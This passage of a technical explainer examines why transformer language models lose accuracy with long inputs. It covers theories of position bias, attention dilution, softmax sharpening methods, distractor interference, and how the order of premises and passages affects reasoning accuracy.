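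The U shape in this example depends on how much attention contributes in total over all the layers. With the same equal averaging, ten layers give (0.905, 0.078, 0.017), so the end no longer has an advantage. If attention supplies only a tenth of each layer's result, ten layers give (0.304, 0.194, 0.502) and the U returns.

### Three mathematical accounts

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proved that causal masking shifts attention toward early tokens as layers accumulate, and that distance-based positional encodings partly offset this shift. Its theory left out residual connections and predicted that only the first token would matter in a deep enough model. Real models don't behave this way, and two theories from early 2026 include residual connections.

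**Random weights.** Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extended the averaging in the example to long inputs. For causal averaging alone, the influence on the last token is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

Here $H$ is the number of layers and $x$ is the position as a share of the input, close to 0 at the start and 1 at the end. With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere. With two layers, it is 2.30 at $x = 0.1$, 0.69 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $x = 0.9$. Residual connections add a spike at $x = 1$ with weight $(1-\alpha)^H$, where $\alpha$ is attention's share of each layer.

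The derivation assumes random weights and the same $\alpha$ in every layer, and it leaves out normalisation and the networks that process each token separately. Its predictions still had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the influence of each input position in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. Influence here means how strongly a small change in one input token's vector changes the last token's final vector. Removing rotary position embedding made almost no difference before training, because rotating random vectors leaves them random.

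The formula predicts that, apart from a spike on the last token, influence falls all the way from the start of the input to the end. In a position sweep, a passage just before the question should therefore have less influence than one in the middle, but Liu and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the trained Qwen2 model, Chowdhury found that the influence of the end was spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, which suggests that a broad preference for recent text is largely learned.

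Training did not remove the valley in that model. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. In a separate run, the valley deepened over the first 100 training steps. Both results come from one small model with half a billion parameters.

**Measured mixing.** In Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, each layer has its own attention share $\lambda_t$:

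$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

$I$ leaves each token's vector unchanged, and $A^{(t)}$ contains the weights the layer uses to mix tokens. Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives the influence of every input token on the last one. The researchers proved that causal masking pushes influence toward the start, while weaker mixing and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens push it toward the end. The proofs assume that a later token never puts more of its weight on any opening stretch of the text than an earlier token does. This was almost always true in the models they examined.

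They also worked out that, as the number of layers grows without limit, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ stays finite. If the sum grows without limit, all the influence ends up on the first token, as the earlier theory predicted.

To test the theory, they compared its profiles with the measured influence in ten trained models on three collections of text. Turning the predicted profile into the measured one would require moving influence by an average of 0.62 of the input's length for predictions without residual connections, 0.60 with $\lambda_t$ fixed at one half and 0.09 with the values measured in each model. The poor fit for one half matches the ten-layer example. However, the measured values come from trained models, so the good fit doesn't show that the models had the same profile before training. The main tests also used inputs of only 256 tokens.

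*Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) uses methods from the physics of interacting particles to model each token as a point on a circle. Each point moves toward the points of earlier tokens, and tokens nearer in the sequence pull harder. This extra pull imitates ALiBi, a positional encoding that lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. The starting points are random and independent, and time represents the transformer's depth.

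They proved that if the time is short enough, the last point's match with an earlier one is best near the start of the input, falls to a single minimum, then rises again toward the end. Here the positional encoding causes the rise toward the end, which covers nearby tokens in general, unlike Chowdhury's spike.

But the proof predicts only a tiny effect. In an input of $N$ tokens, the part of the accuracy that depends on position shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and the rest is close to chance. A 22-point loss over 3,000 tokens of Wikipedia passages is far larger, so the proof explains the shape of the curve but not the size of the loss.

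### Influence and accuracy

All three theories describe how much an input token affects the output, not whether the model uses it correctly. The first position usually holds a start marker with no meaning of its own, yet trained models tend to give it a great deal of attention. The start of the input can therefore have a strong influence on the output without the model using evidence there any better. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and task accuracy for future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures accuracy.

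Some of the 2023 results support a role for the causal mask. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder lets every input token attend to every other. On inputs within its 2,048-token training length, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the evidence. On longer inputs, its accuracy also followed a U shape, with the lowest accuracy when the evidence was in the middle, so this pattern can occur without a causal mask over the input.

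Other results are hard to explain by architecture. The Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate only when the evidence was near the end of the input, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion were more accurate when it was near either end than in the middle. All three have causal masks and residual connections, which should favour the start. Fine-tuning also halved the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions in the 13-billion version, from about 20 points to 10, without changing its architecture.

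A direct test would measure influence and accuracy at each position in the same model, before and after training it to use information in the middle of the input. If accuracy became even across positions while the influence profile stayed U-shaped, the profile could not be the cause of the lower accuracy in the middle.

### Training tasks that reward the start or the end

A model could also learn to favour certain positions because its training rewards this. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology, using lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the models had to reproduce the whole list in any order, which requires long-term memory for all positions equally. In running span, they had to reproduce only the last one to seven items.

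Free recall produced primacy, and running span produced recency. The primacy was mostly in the order of recall, since the models recalled nearly every item but started from the beginning of the list. When trained on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled the middle of the list less accurately than the ends. The Llama model still recalled almost everything, although it started from both ends. Filling in blanks in lists of symbols produced similar U-shaped curves, but the U was again much weaker in the Llama model.

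The recency effect is unsurprising, because training required the last items more often. The primacy effect needs another cause, since free recall requires every item equally. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the task with two other designs. A recurrent network, which reads a list strictly from left to right, also favoured the start, but T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, did not. This suggests that one-directional processing leads a model to favour the start even when the task requires every item equally, although the two designs differ in other ways too.

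They also disrupted the attention layers that put most weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. This removed the primacy effect and lowered recall over the whole list, but had no significant effect on running span. Disrupting whole layers may damage more than the sink. When Rizwan and colleagues trained four tiny models with different attention designs, the size of the sink and the position bias varied independently.

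These experiments show that a mixture of memory demands is enough to produce a U-shaped curve. They don't measure how often each demand occurs in ordinary training text, so it is uncertain how much of the curve in commercial models comes from this mixture.

Training can also reduce the bias. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that ordinary long-text training gives too little practice with evidence in the middle. It reports that Mistral-7B lost much less information from the middle after training on questions about short segments of roughly 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

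*LongCrafter* (2026) makes a closer comparison by training the same two open models on different sets of long-text questions. After training on the paper's own set, both models found the right document among 20 almost perfectly in all five positions tested. With other training sets, accuracy fell as the document moved later, to about 71% for one version of Llama-3.1-8B and 40% for one version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each model's architecture stayed the same, so the training data determined whether position affected retrieval. The test doesn't show whether reasoning accuracy became equally even across positions.

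For two-fact questions like those of Levy and colleagues, better retrieval may be enough. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a factual question about the same passage. The effect of position on reasoning largely disappeared when they counted only cases where the model answered the factual question correctly. This check is imperfect because a model that guessed would answer half of the factual questions correctly. It also covers only differences between positions, and Du and colleagues found that long inputs can lower accuracy even when a model can recite the evidence.

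### Long distances are rare in training

Positional encoding could favour evidence near the end of the text, because that evidence is closer to the question and rotary position embedding weakens links over long distances. A second reason is that models train far less on long distances than on short ones.

In a training text of $L$ tokens, the number of pairs of tokens at distance $i$ is

$$f(i) = L - i$$

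A text of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at a distance of 2,047. About a quarter of all pairs are at least 1,024 tokens apart, and about 6% at least 1,536. Real collections also contain many shorter texts, which have no long distances. In one widely used collection, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the two shares were below 20% and 5% (*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*).

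They then trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of up to 4,096. Every 10 billion training tokens, they measured each model's effective length, the longest input in which it could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens after that distance between tokens had occurred about 100 billion times in their training. The number of times a distance occurred in training therefore predicted effective length better than the total amount of training did.

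STRING, a change made after training, gives stronger evidence. It replaces rare distances with common ones when the model reads an input. In a text of nine tokens, the distances from the last token back to each of the nine are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. STRING drops 6, 7 and 8 as too rare and changes the sequence to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. It then adds a small constant to the first six numbers so that the model doesn't treat distant tokens as immediate neighbours. This raised the scores of seven open models on the four-number test by 18 points on average, without further training. The models must already have been able to use much of the distant text, but the unfamiliar distances had hindered them.

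This account predicts the greatest loss when the evidence is at the start of a text, furthest from a question at the end. An and colleagues found this pattern in 13 open models, where most failures involved evidence in the first third. The account can't by itself explain a U-shaped curve, in which models use evidence at the start better than evidence in the middle, because the start is further from the question. It does fit the one-sided curves that Veseli and colleagues found in nearly full windows, where rare distances could cancel the advantage of the start.

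Masked filler leaves a gap in the position numbers, so unfamiliar distances may also contribute to the harm it causes. Attention dilution, by contrast, doesn't favour one position on its own, because competing tokens take attention weight from the evidence wherever it appears.

Models without positional encoding could help separate these causes. Kimi K3 has none, but three quarters of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running memory that fades as new tokens arrive, and this fading could itself favour recent text. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores for inputs of up to a million tokens but no results broken down by the position of the evidence.

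## Whether attention dilution explains the loss

Attention dilution could lower accuracy wherever the evidence appears in the input, because every added token takes some attention weight away from the evidence. In Liu's tests, a model's drop in accuracy tracked the weight on the evidence much more closely than it tracked input length, which fits this explanation. The attention formula gives the expected dilution at a given length.

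### How the weight falls with length

Suppose the evidence is one token and each of $n$ other tokens has a score lower by $m$. The attention formula then simplifies to

$$a^* = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-m}}$$

With a margin of $m = 8$, the evidence has about 3,000 times the weight of any single competitor. It receives 75% of the total weight when there are 1,000 competitors, but only 9% when there are 32,000. Adding one token that scores as high as the evidence to the 1,000 competitors reduces the evidence's share from 75% to 43%, as much as adding about 3,000 ordinary tokens would.

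Solving the formula for $m$ gives the margin that keeps the weight at a chosen level:

$$m = \ln n + \ln\frac{a^*}{1 - a^*}$$

| Competing tokens | Margin for half the weight | Margin for 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 32,000 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

Each doubling of the input adds only 0.69 to the margin. Real competitors have unequal scores, and *Sessa (2026)*, a paper on an alternative attention design, proves a bound for that case. If the top token leads its strongest competitor by at least $\ln((n-1)/\delta)$, where $n$ now counts all tokens, the top token's weight is at least $1 - \delta$.

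### A proof that attention must spread out

The margin can't keep growing if the scores that softmax converts into weights have a fixed range. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that these scores do have a fixed range in standard transformers.

The proof starts from the vocabulary. It is finite, so the tokens' starting vectors all lie within a bounded region. The layers are continuous functions, and attention only averages vectors, so the vectors stay within bounds however long the input is. Queries and keys are therefore bounded too, and so are their dot products. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$, no token's weight can exceed

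$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the attention temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. It is separate from the temperature that controls random sampling of the output. Since $\delta$ and $\theta$ are fixed, the limit falls to zero as $n$ grows.

The theorem assumes a temperature above zero and heads that attend to the whole input, so it doesn't apply to heads limited to a short window. It also doesn't apply to designs whose weights need not add up to 1. The Differential Transformer subtracts one attention pattern from another, but Veličković and colleagues doubt that this avoids the problem, and *SEMA (2025)* argues that the model's attention still disperses.

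**The theorem leaves room for sharp attention in some heads at every length that current models accept.** Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in each head of Gemma 2B, an open model, on about 4,000 tokens of program code. The spread averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. If the spreads stayed the same in longer inputs, a head with the average spread could give no token more than about 1% of its weight at 32,000 tokens. The head with the widest spread could still give one token 99% at that length and 72% at a million tokens.

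The researchers also trained a small network with a single attention head to name the category of the largest number in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Guessing would score 10%. The head's attention visibly spread out as the sets grew, but the task also got harder. The numbers came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so the two largest differ by about 0.06 on average in a set of 16 and by 0.00006 in a set of 16,384. Some of the lost accuracy may come from these finer comparisons.

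### How fast the margin must grow

The equal-score formula treats competitors as a uniform crowd. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, instead let the scores vary at random and ask how high the best of them is likely to be. In their model, $N$ distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that accuracy is at most

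$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$$

Here $b$ is the highest score a distractor can have while leaving the evidence enough weight, $a_0$ is the accuracy when the evidence has too little weight, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that one distractor scores below $b$. If $b$ is four standard deviations and $a_0$ is zero, accuracy is at most 97% with 1,000 distractors and 36% with 32,000. The highest of $N$ scores grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so the evidence's score has to grow at least that fast.

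That growth is necessary but not sufficient, because the proof counts only the strongest distractor. With $\sigma = 1$ and an attention temperature of 1, an evidence score of 4.6 roughly matches the highest-scoring of 32,000 distractors, but the others together leave the evidence only about 0.2% of the weight. The evidence would need a score of about 10.9 to receive half the weight, close to the 10.4 needed when all competitors score equally.

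A model can also widen its margins by multiplying all scores by a larger number, which is the same as lowering the temperature. Theories differ on how fast this multiplier should grow with $n$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derived growth in proportion to $\log n$ for tokens that are all about equally similar. If the scores are random and normally distributed, the multiplier can grow more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, because the top score moves further from the other scores as $n$ grows.

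Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, derive both results from one rule. If $N(t)$ is the number of tokens scoring within $t$ of the top score, including the top token, the multiplier must be of the order of the largest value of $\ln N(t)/t$. For example, if ten tokens are within 0.5 of the top score and a thousand are within 3, the two values are 4.6 and 2.3, so the ten close tokens matter more than the hundreds of more distant ones. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that the critical temperature depends on how densely keys are clustered around the query.

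Distractors in real text are rarely independent, because documents repeat themselves. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, separates two effects of repetition. Ten exact copies of a distractor take ten times its weight but don't raise the highest score. Making a fixed number of distractors more alike lowers the expected logarithm of their total weight. So repetition can hurt by adding tokens, even though similarity among a fixed set of distractors helps.

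Ghaffari and colleagues checked their assumptions in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, using the logarithm of the attention that each distractor sentence received. With 100 sentences, the highest value averaged 3.02 standard deviations above the typical one in Gemma and 2.96 in Llama, close to the $\sqrt{2 \ln 100}$ of about 3.03. This match is limited support for their assumptions because the square-root formula is accurate only for very large $N$. The expected maximum of 100 independent normal values is about 2.5, so attention in both models produced stronger extremes than the theory assumes. With 50 sentences, Gemma's average was 4.18, well above even the square-root estimate of 2.80.

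### Sharpening attention as inputs grow

If dilution causes the loss, sharper attention in longer inputs should restore accuracy. Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi (2025) introduced in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. With equal competitors, the weight on the evidence becomes

$$a^* = \frac{1}{1 + n^{1 - sm}}$$

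The weight now rises with length if the margin exceeds $1/s$ and falls if the margin is smaller. With $s = 0.2$ and a margin of 8, the weight rises from 98% among 1,000 competitors to 99.8% among 32,000. With ordinary softmax, it would fall from 75% to 9%.

Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then asked them to recall a seven-digit number from a longer text. The standard model failed beyond short inputs, while the model with Scalable-Softmax, a modified attention formula, still found the number fairly reliably at about ten times the training length. In an example with 8,000 tokens, every attention head in the standard model gave the number almost no weight. This is stronger evidence for dilution than a correlation would be, because retrieval improved when Nakanishi changed the formula.

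The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dilution, though, because Nakanishi also raised the base of the rotary position embedding 50-fold in every model before testing, without retraining. This made the standard model worse even on short texts, so part of its failure may come from the altered position embedding. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism (2025)* offers some independent support. In its tests, Scalable-Softmax improved recall of a hidden passkey with nearly every positional encoding.

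**Adding Scalable-Softmax to an existing model helps less.** When Nakanishi switched to it for the last eighth of training, or after training, retrieval improved but stayed far below that of the model trained with it from the start.

Some developers already multiply attention scores by a factor that grows with input length. According to Chen and colleagues, this factor grows as $\log n$ in Qwen's method and as $(\log n)^2$ in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. Hayase and Karakida tried different powers of $\log n$ on Qwen-7B-Chat, which had a training length of 8,192 tokens. The best power was about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768, compared with 1 in Qwen's own method. When a small GPT model learned its own multipliers, they grew as $\log n$ to a power of 0.4 to 0.5. The Qwen result is for next-token prediction, which was a poor guide to accuracy in Levy and colleagues' tests.

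Too much sharpening is also harmful. In Chen and colleagues' model, a multiplier above the critical level makes each token attend only to itself, so attention no longer passes information between tokens. Park shows that strong sharpening can also concentrate attention on a distractor that scores highly.

Veličković and colleagues tried a method that sharpens an attention head only when its weights have spread out. On the largest-number task, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 numbers and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. It worked better on Gemma 2B, improving accuracy on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, but only when the model was fine-tuned with it. *TabICLv2 (2026)* describes Selective Attention, which instead computes a temperature from each query.

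These experiments show that sharpening can restore retrieval in small models trained with it. None tests whether it restores reasoning accuracy in a large current model.

### Irrelevant sentences, rival codes and outdated values

Even very short added text can lower accuracy. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems (*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*). Liu cites their study as evidence that a single such sentence can harm reasoning in a short input.

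The number of added tokens alone can't explain this loss. Adding a 15-token sentence to a 60-token problem, with a margin of 8, lowers the weight on the evidence only from 98.0% to 97.5%. To reduce it much further, the new sentence would have to contain a strong competitor, such as a number that looks relevant. Attention might also work properly while the reasoning goes wrong. School problems usually need every number they give, so a model may use the 34 in "the baker is 34 years old" simply because it is a number.

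Ghaffari and colleagues directly varied the number of competing sentences. They gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence containing a secret code among 50 other sentences, some of which they replaced with decoys that had the same wording but a different code.

| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
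| Random choice among the codes | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The researchers interpret the steep drop as a sign that a few confusable decoys cause most of the loss in accuracy. But, as with the rival codes in Liu's experiment, nothing marks one code as correct. With 15 trials per column, the model's scores are about what guessing would produce. Distractors that left the question answerable did not lower accuracy, which stayed at 100% with up to 400 unrelated sentences and with up to 100 sentences giving codes under other labels, such as "backup code".

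A separate test used 300 records of the form "X's castle is Y", about 20,000 tokens long, with a different character in each, so the question had one correct answer. Both models scored 100% when the other records were unrelated, but with these records accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 96.7% for GPT-4.1. Claude's loss was statistically significant, but about a third of its calls failed and were excluded. When the other characters shared the right character's surname, which should make them stronger distractors, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%. Similarity in wording alone therefore doesn't predict how much a distractor lowers accuracy.

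Tests of **proactive interference** measure how earlier values compete with the latest one when the question is still answerable. The input updates the same item many times, for example "rolls in stock: 40", "rolls in stock: 12", then "rolls in stock: 28", and the model has to give the latest value. The earlier values disrupt its recall. According to research that Liu cites, accuracy falls log-linearly toward zero as updates accumulate, so each doubling of the number of updates lowers accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points.

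The dilution formula predicts a similar decline. If the latest value's attention score exceeds that of each of $k$ older values by $m$, its attention weight is $1/(1 + k e^{-m})$. Plotted against $\ln k$, this is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. However, the same decline could occur if the model attended to all the values but lost track of their order. The latest value is also the closest to the question, so a general preference for recent text should help the model. Any explanation of the failure has to show why that preference isn't enough.

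### Objections to dilution as the cause

**A low attention weight on the evidence need not cause a wrong answer.** Liu's results show only a correlation. An earlier layer may have copied the evidence into other tokens, and a later head can then use it while giving the original tokens almost no weight. The loss is also larger than a simple dilution account would predict. If the probability of the right answer were proportional to the weight, halving the weight would halve the probability, but Liu's fitted relation for Qwen2.5-1.5B implies a fall to about a fifth.

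**A model has many attention heads.** The spreads in Gemma 2B show how much they can differ. At 32,000 tokens, a head with the narrowest spread could give a token no more than about 0.03% of its weight, while one with the widest could concentrate almost entirely on one token. An average over all heads would show severe dilution even if a few sharp heads still focused on the evidence. Ghaffari and colleagues accept this limit and present their theorem as a model of one retrieval step, not of a whole language model.

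**Attention sinks** complicate the measurement, because a sink, usually the first token, can absorb a head's surplus attention weight. Suppose a sink scores 2 points above the evidence, and the evidence still scores 8 points above the other tokens. The evidence's weight then starts lower and falls much less with length, from 11% among 1,000 tokens to 5% among 32,000, compared with a fall from 75% to 9% without the sink.

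An attention sink's effect on the output depends on its value vector. If that vector is close to zero, the sink mostly makes the head's output smaller, without mixing in misleading content. It doesn't change how much attention the evidence gets relative to the filler. Liu did not remove the sink's share from the measurements, so a low weight on the evidence can mean that attention went to either the filler or the sink.

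Attention dilution can't explain the MMLU losses that masked filler caused in Liu's replication, because masked filler gets no attention weight.

The failures after perfect recitation that Du and colleagues reported are also hard to explain with attention dilution. Copying a passage requires the model to find the right token at every step, so severe dilution should disrupt copying too. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that interference can occur at each stage where a reasoning problem needs evidence, so it could cause an error at several points. But copying a long passage involves far more lookups than most of these problems do.

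However, each copied token helps the model find the next, and solving a problem may depend on different attention heads with smaller margins. If so, dilution could disrupt the solution without affecting the copy, but the attention formula alone doesn't predict this. GPT-4.1's two errors on the 300 similar records raise the same difficulty on a small scale, because the model cited the correct record both times but answered incorrectly.

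## Changing the order of facts and passages

Shuffling the sentences of an input doesn't change its length or its words, so length alone can't explain a resulting drop in accuracy. Different experiments have found drops of more than 30 percentage points, almost no change, and gains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experimenters shuffle and the task they give the model.

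### What to shuffle, and whether the answer survives

A test can reorder tokens, words, lines, sentences, premises (statements from which a conclusion follows), whole passages or, in a chat, turns. Reordering smaller units can also change what the sentences mean. Shuffling words can turn "the baker owes the miller" into "the miller owes the baker", while swapping two passages leaves every sentence intact.

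Experimenters also choose whether to shuffle the evidence or the filler. Shuffling the evidence tests whether a model can connect facts that appear out of order. Shuffling only the filler tests how the surrounding text affects how well the model finds those facts.

Reordering facts tests a model's reasoning only if the right answer stays the same. In formal logic the order of premises never changes the conclusion, but in ordinary prose it often does. *DIMSUM* (Sharma, Barman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Pat took off his shoes. Pat got in bed." Most readers of the reversed version conclude that Pat got into bed with his shoes on. In another example, John picks 3 apples, Sam picks 4, and "he" then picks 2 more. Most readers take "he" to be Sam, who ends up with 6. If the first two sentences change places, "he" becomes John and Sam has only 4, so a model that changes its answer after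 such a swap has read the text correctly.

### Measuring the shuffle with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how far a new order departs from a reference order. It compares every possible pair of items:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $C$ is the number of pairs that keep their reference order, and $D$ is the number of pairs that are reversed. The order 2, 1, 4, 3 has six pairs. Two of them are reversed (2 before 1, and 4 before 3) and four are not, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. An unchanged order has a tau of 1, a full reversal has −1, and an order with half its pairs reversed has 0.

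Two shuffles with the same tau can differ in difficulty. The orders 4, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 1, 3 both have a tau of 0, but the first keeps steps 1, 2 and 3 together, while the second puts no two successive steps side by side. Tau also doesn't measure how much other text lies between the items.

### Premises out of proof order

Most later work on order builds on *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* by Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024). They wrote logic problems with rules made of invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and gave the model some facts about Alice. The model had to prove another fact about her, stating the rule or fact it used at each step. Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

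The proofs needed 4 to 12 rules, with 200 problems for each number of rules. Each problem appeared with its rules in five orders, from proof order (tau of 1) to its exact reverse (tau of −1), and with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules that the proof didn't need. These are the accuracies for proofs with 12 rules and no distracting ones.

| Tau | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
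| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best in proof order. PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell more as the rules moved further from proof order, by up to 30.5 points. GPT-4-turbo's fell by 12 to 20.5 points, and its lowest score came from the mildest shuffle. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the ranking of GPT-4-turbo's four lower scores is uncertain, but it clearly did better in proof order. The two weaker models already scored so low at this proof length that reordering could not reduce their accuracy much. In easier settings, reordering lowered their accuracy from over 65% to below 25%. Adding distracting rules lowered the accuracy of GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L further and widened the gap between orders.

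PaLM 2-L relied on an invented fact in 8.5% of problems when the rules were listed in proof order, and this rate rose steadily to 30.0% as the order approached the reverse. Chen, Chi and colleagues think that models tend to apply rules in the order listed, and make up a missing fact when the next rule doesn't apply yet. That explanation fits PaLM 2-L's steady rise better than it fits GPT-4-turbo's results, where the rate jumped from 1.5% to 11.5% with the mildest shuffle and then stayed between 10.0% and 12.5%.

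### Reordered school mathematics

The same researchers built R-GSM from GSM8K problems with at least five sentences. They kept the question at the end, reordered the other sentences, edited words where the grammar required it, and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same. They left out problems that could not be safely reordered, such as those that recount a fixed series of events. This produced 220 pairs of original and reordered problems.

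The published percentages imply the following counts of problems that each model solved in only one version.

| Model | Original accuracy | Reordered accuracy | Solved only in original order | Solved only when reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

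PaLM 2-L's result is statistically the weakest of the four, but even its split of 23 to 8 gives a p of about 0.01 on the exact McNemar test. The losses still overstate what a random reordering would do, because Chen, Chi and colleagues found candidates for rewriting with a program that tried alternative orders until a model failed. R-GSM therefore measures how much an unfavourable order can lower accuracy.

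Labelling how the sentences relate can help models solve problems like these. Sharma and colleagues marked, for example, one event as following another or as mere background. With these labels, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on harder GSM8K problems rose from 79.2% to 88.2%, and Llama 3.1-70B solved all the reordered examples printed in the 2024 paper. But Llama 3.1-70B also wrote the labels for the smaller models, so the labels may have included part of its solution. Sharma and colleagues also didn't compare the benefit in ordered and reordered versions of the same problems.

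### Documents with or against the reasoning chain

Answering a multi-hop question requires facts from several documents in sequence. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a model needs one document that names the director and another that gives that person's birthplace. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,417 such questions from the MuSiQue collection, each of which needs two to four documents out of as many as 20. They placed the needed documents in the order of the reasoning (forward), in reverse (backward) or in the collection's original arbitrary order.

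Order had a much smaller effect than in the logic problems. Of eight Qwen and Llama models answering without written reasoning, four did better with forward order and four with backward order, and no difference exceeded 2.6 points. After training on MuSiQue, all eight did better with forward order, by 2.7 to 8.1 points. The training documents were in no systematic order, so this advantage did not simply come from training on forward-ordered documents.

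Many of these questions may not need the full chain. When the researchers removed the document for the first step, accuracy fell but stayed relatively high, so models often guessed or found a shortcut. The order of the documents can't matter much when a model answers a question from the document for the last step alone.

The researchers also varied the gaps between the needed documents. They kept these documents in forward order, put the last one at the end of the input, and inserted zero to five irrelevant documents between each pair. The accuracy of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B generally fell as the gaps grew, while that of the trained versions fell less. Wider gaps also pushed the earlier documents further from the question, so the test can't separate the effect of the distance between documents from the effect of their distance to the question.

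*Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) removes the irrelevant documents and reports results for every possible order of the rest, which means 24 orders for a four-document question. It finds that accuracy depends significantly on the order and proposes repeating the documents as a remedy. Two copies of the order 2, 1 give 2, 1, 2, 1, which contains 1 followed by 2. Three documents in reverse order need three copies before 1, 2 and 3 appear in sequence, so a worse original order requires a longer input.

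Shuffling passages can also change the position of the evidence. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to pick the most relevant of several passages. Shuffling the passages lowered its F1 score from 0.49 to 0.45, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.48 to 0.43. The paper reports the second drop as 11.62%, which is relative to the original score; the absolute drop is 0.05. The task doesn't require multi-step reasoning, so a bias toward passages in certain positions could explain the loss.

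### Where order matters little, or shuffling helps

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle lists who is in front of whom, one neighbouring pair at a time, and ends with a question about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2.

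This doesn't contradict the 2024 logic results, because the statements were in random order both before and after the reshuffle, with tau averaging 0 in both versions. Also, the person at the front of the line in these puzzles is never behind anyone, so a single statement about that person can settle the question without the rest of the chain.

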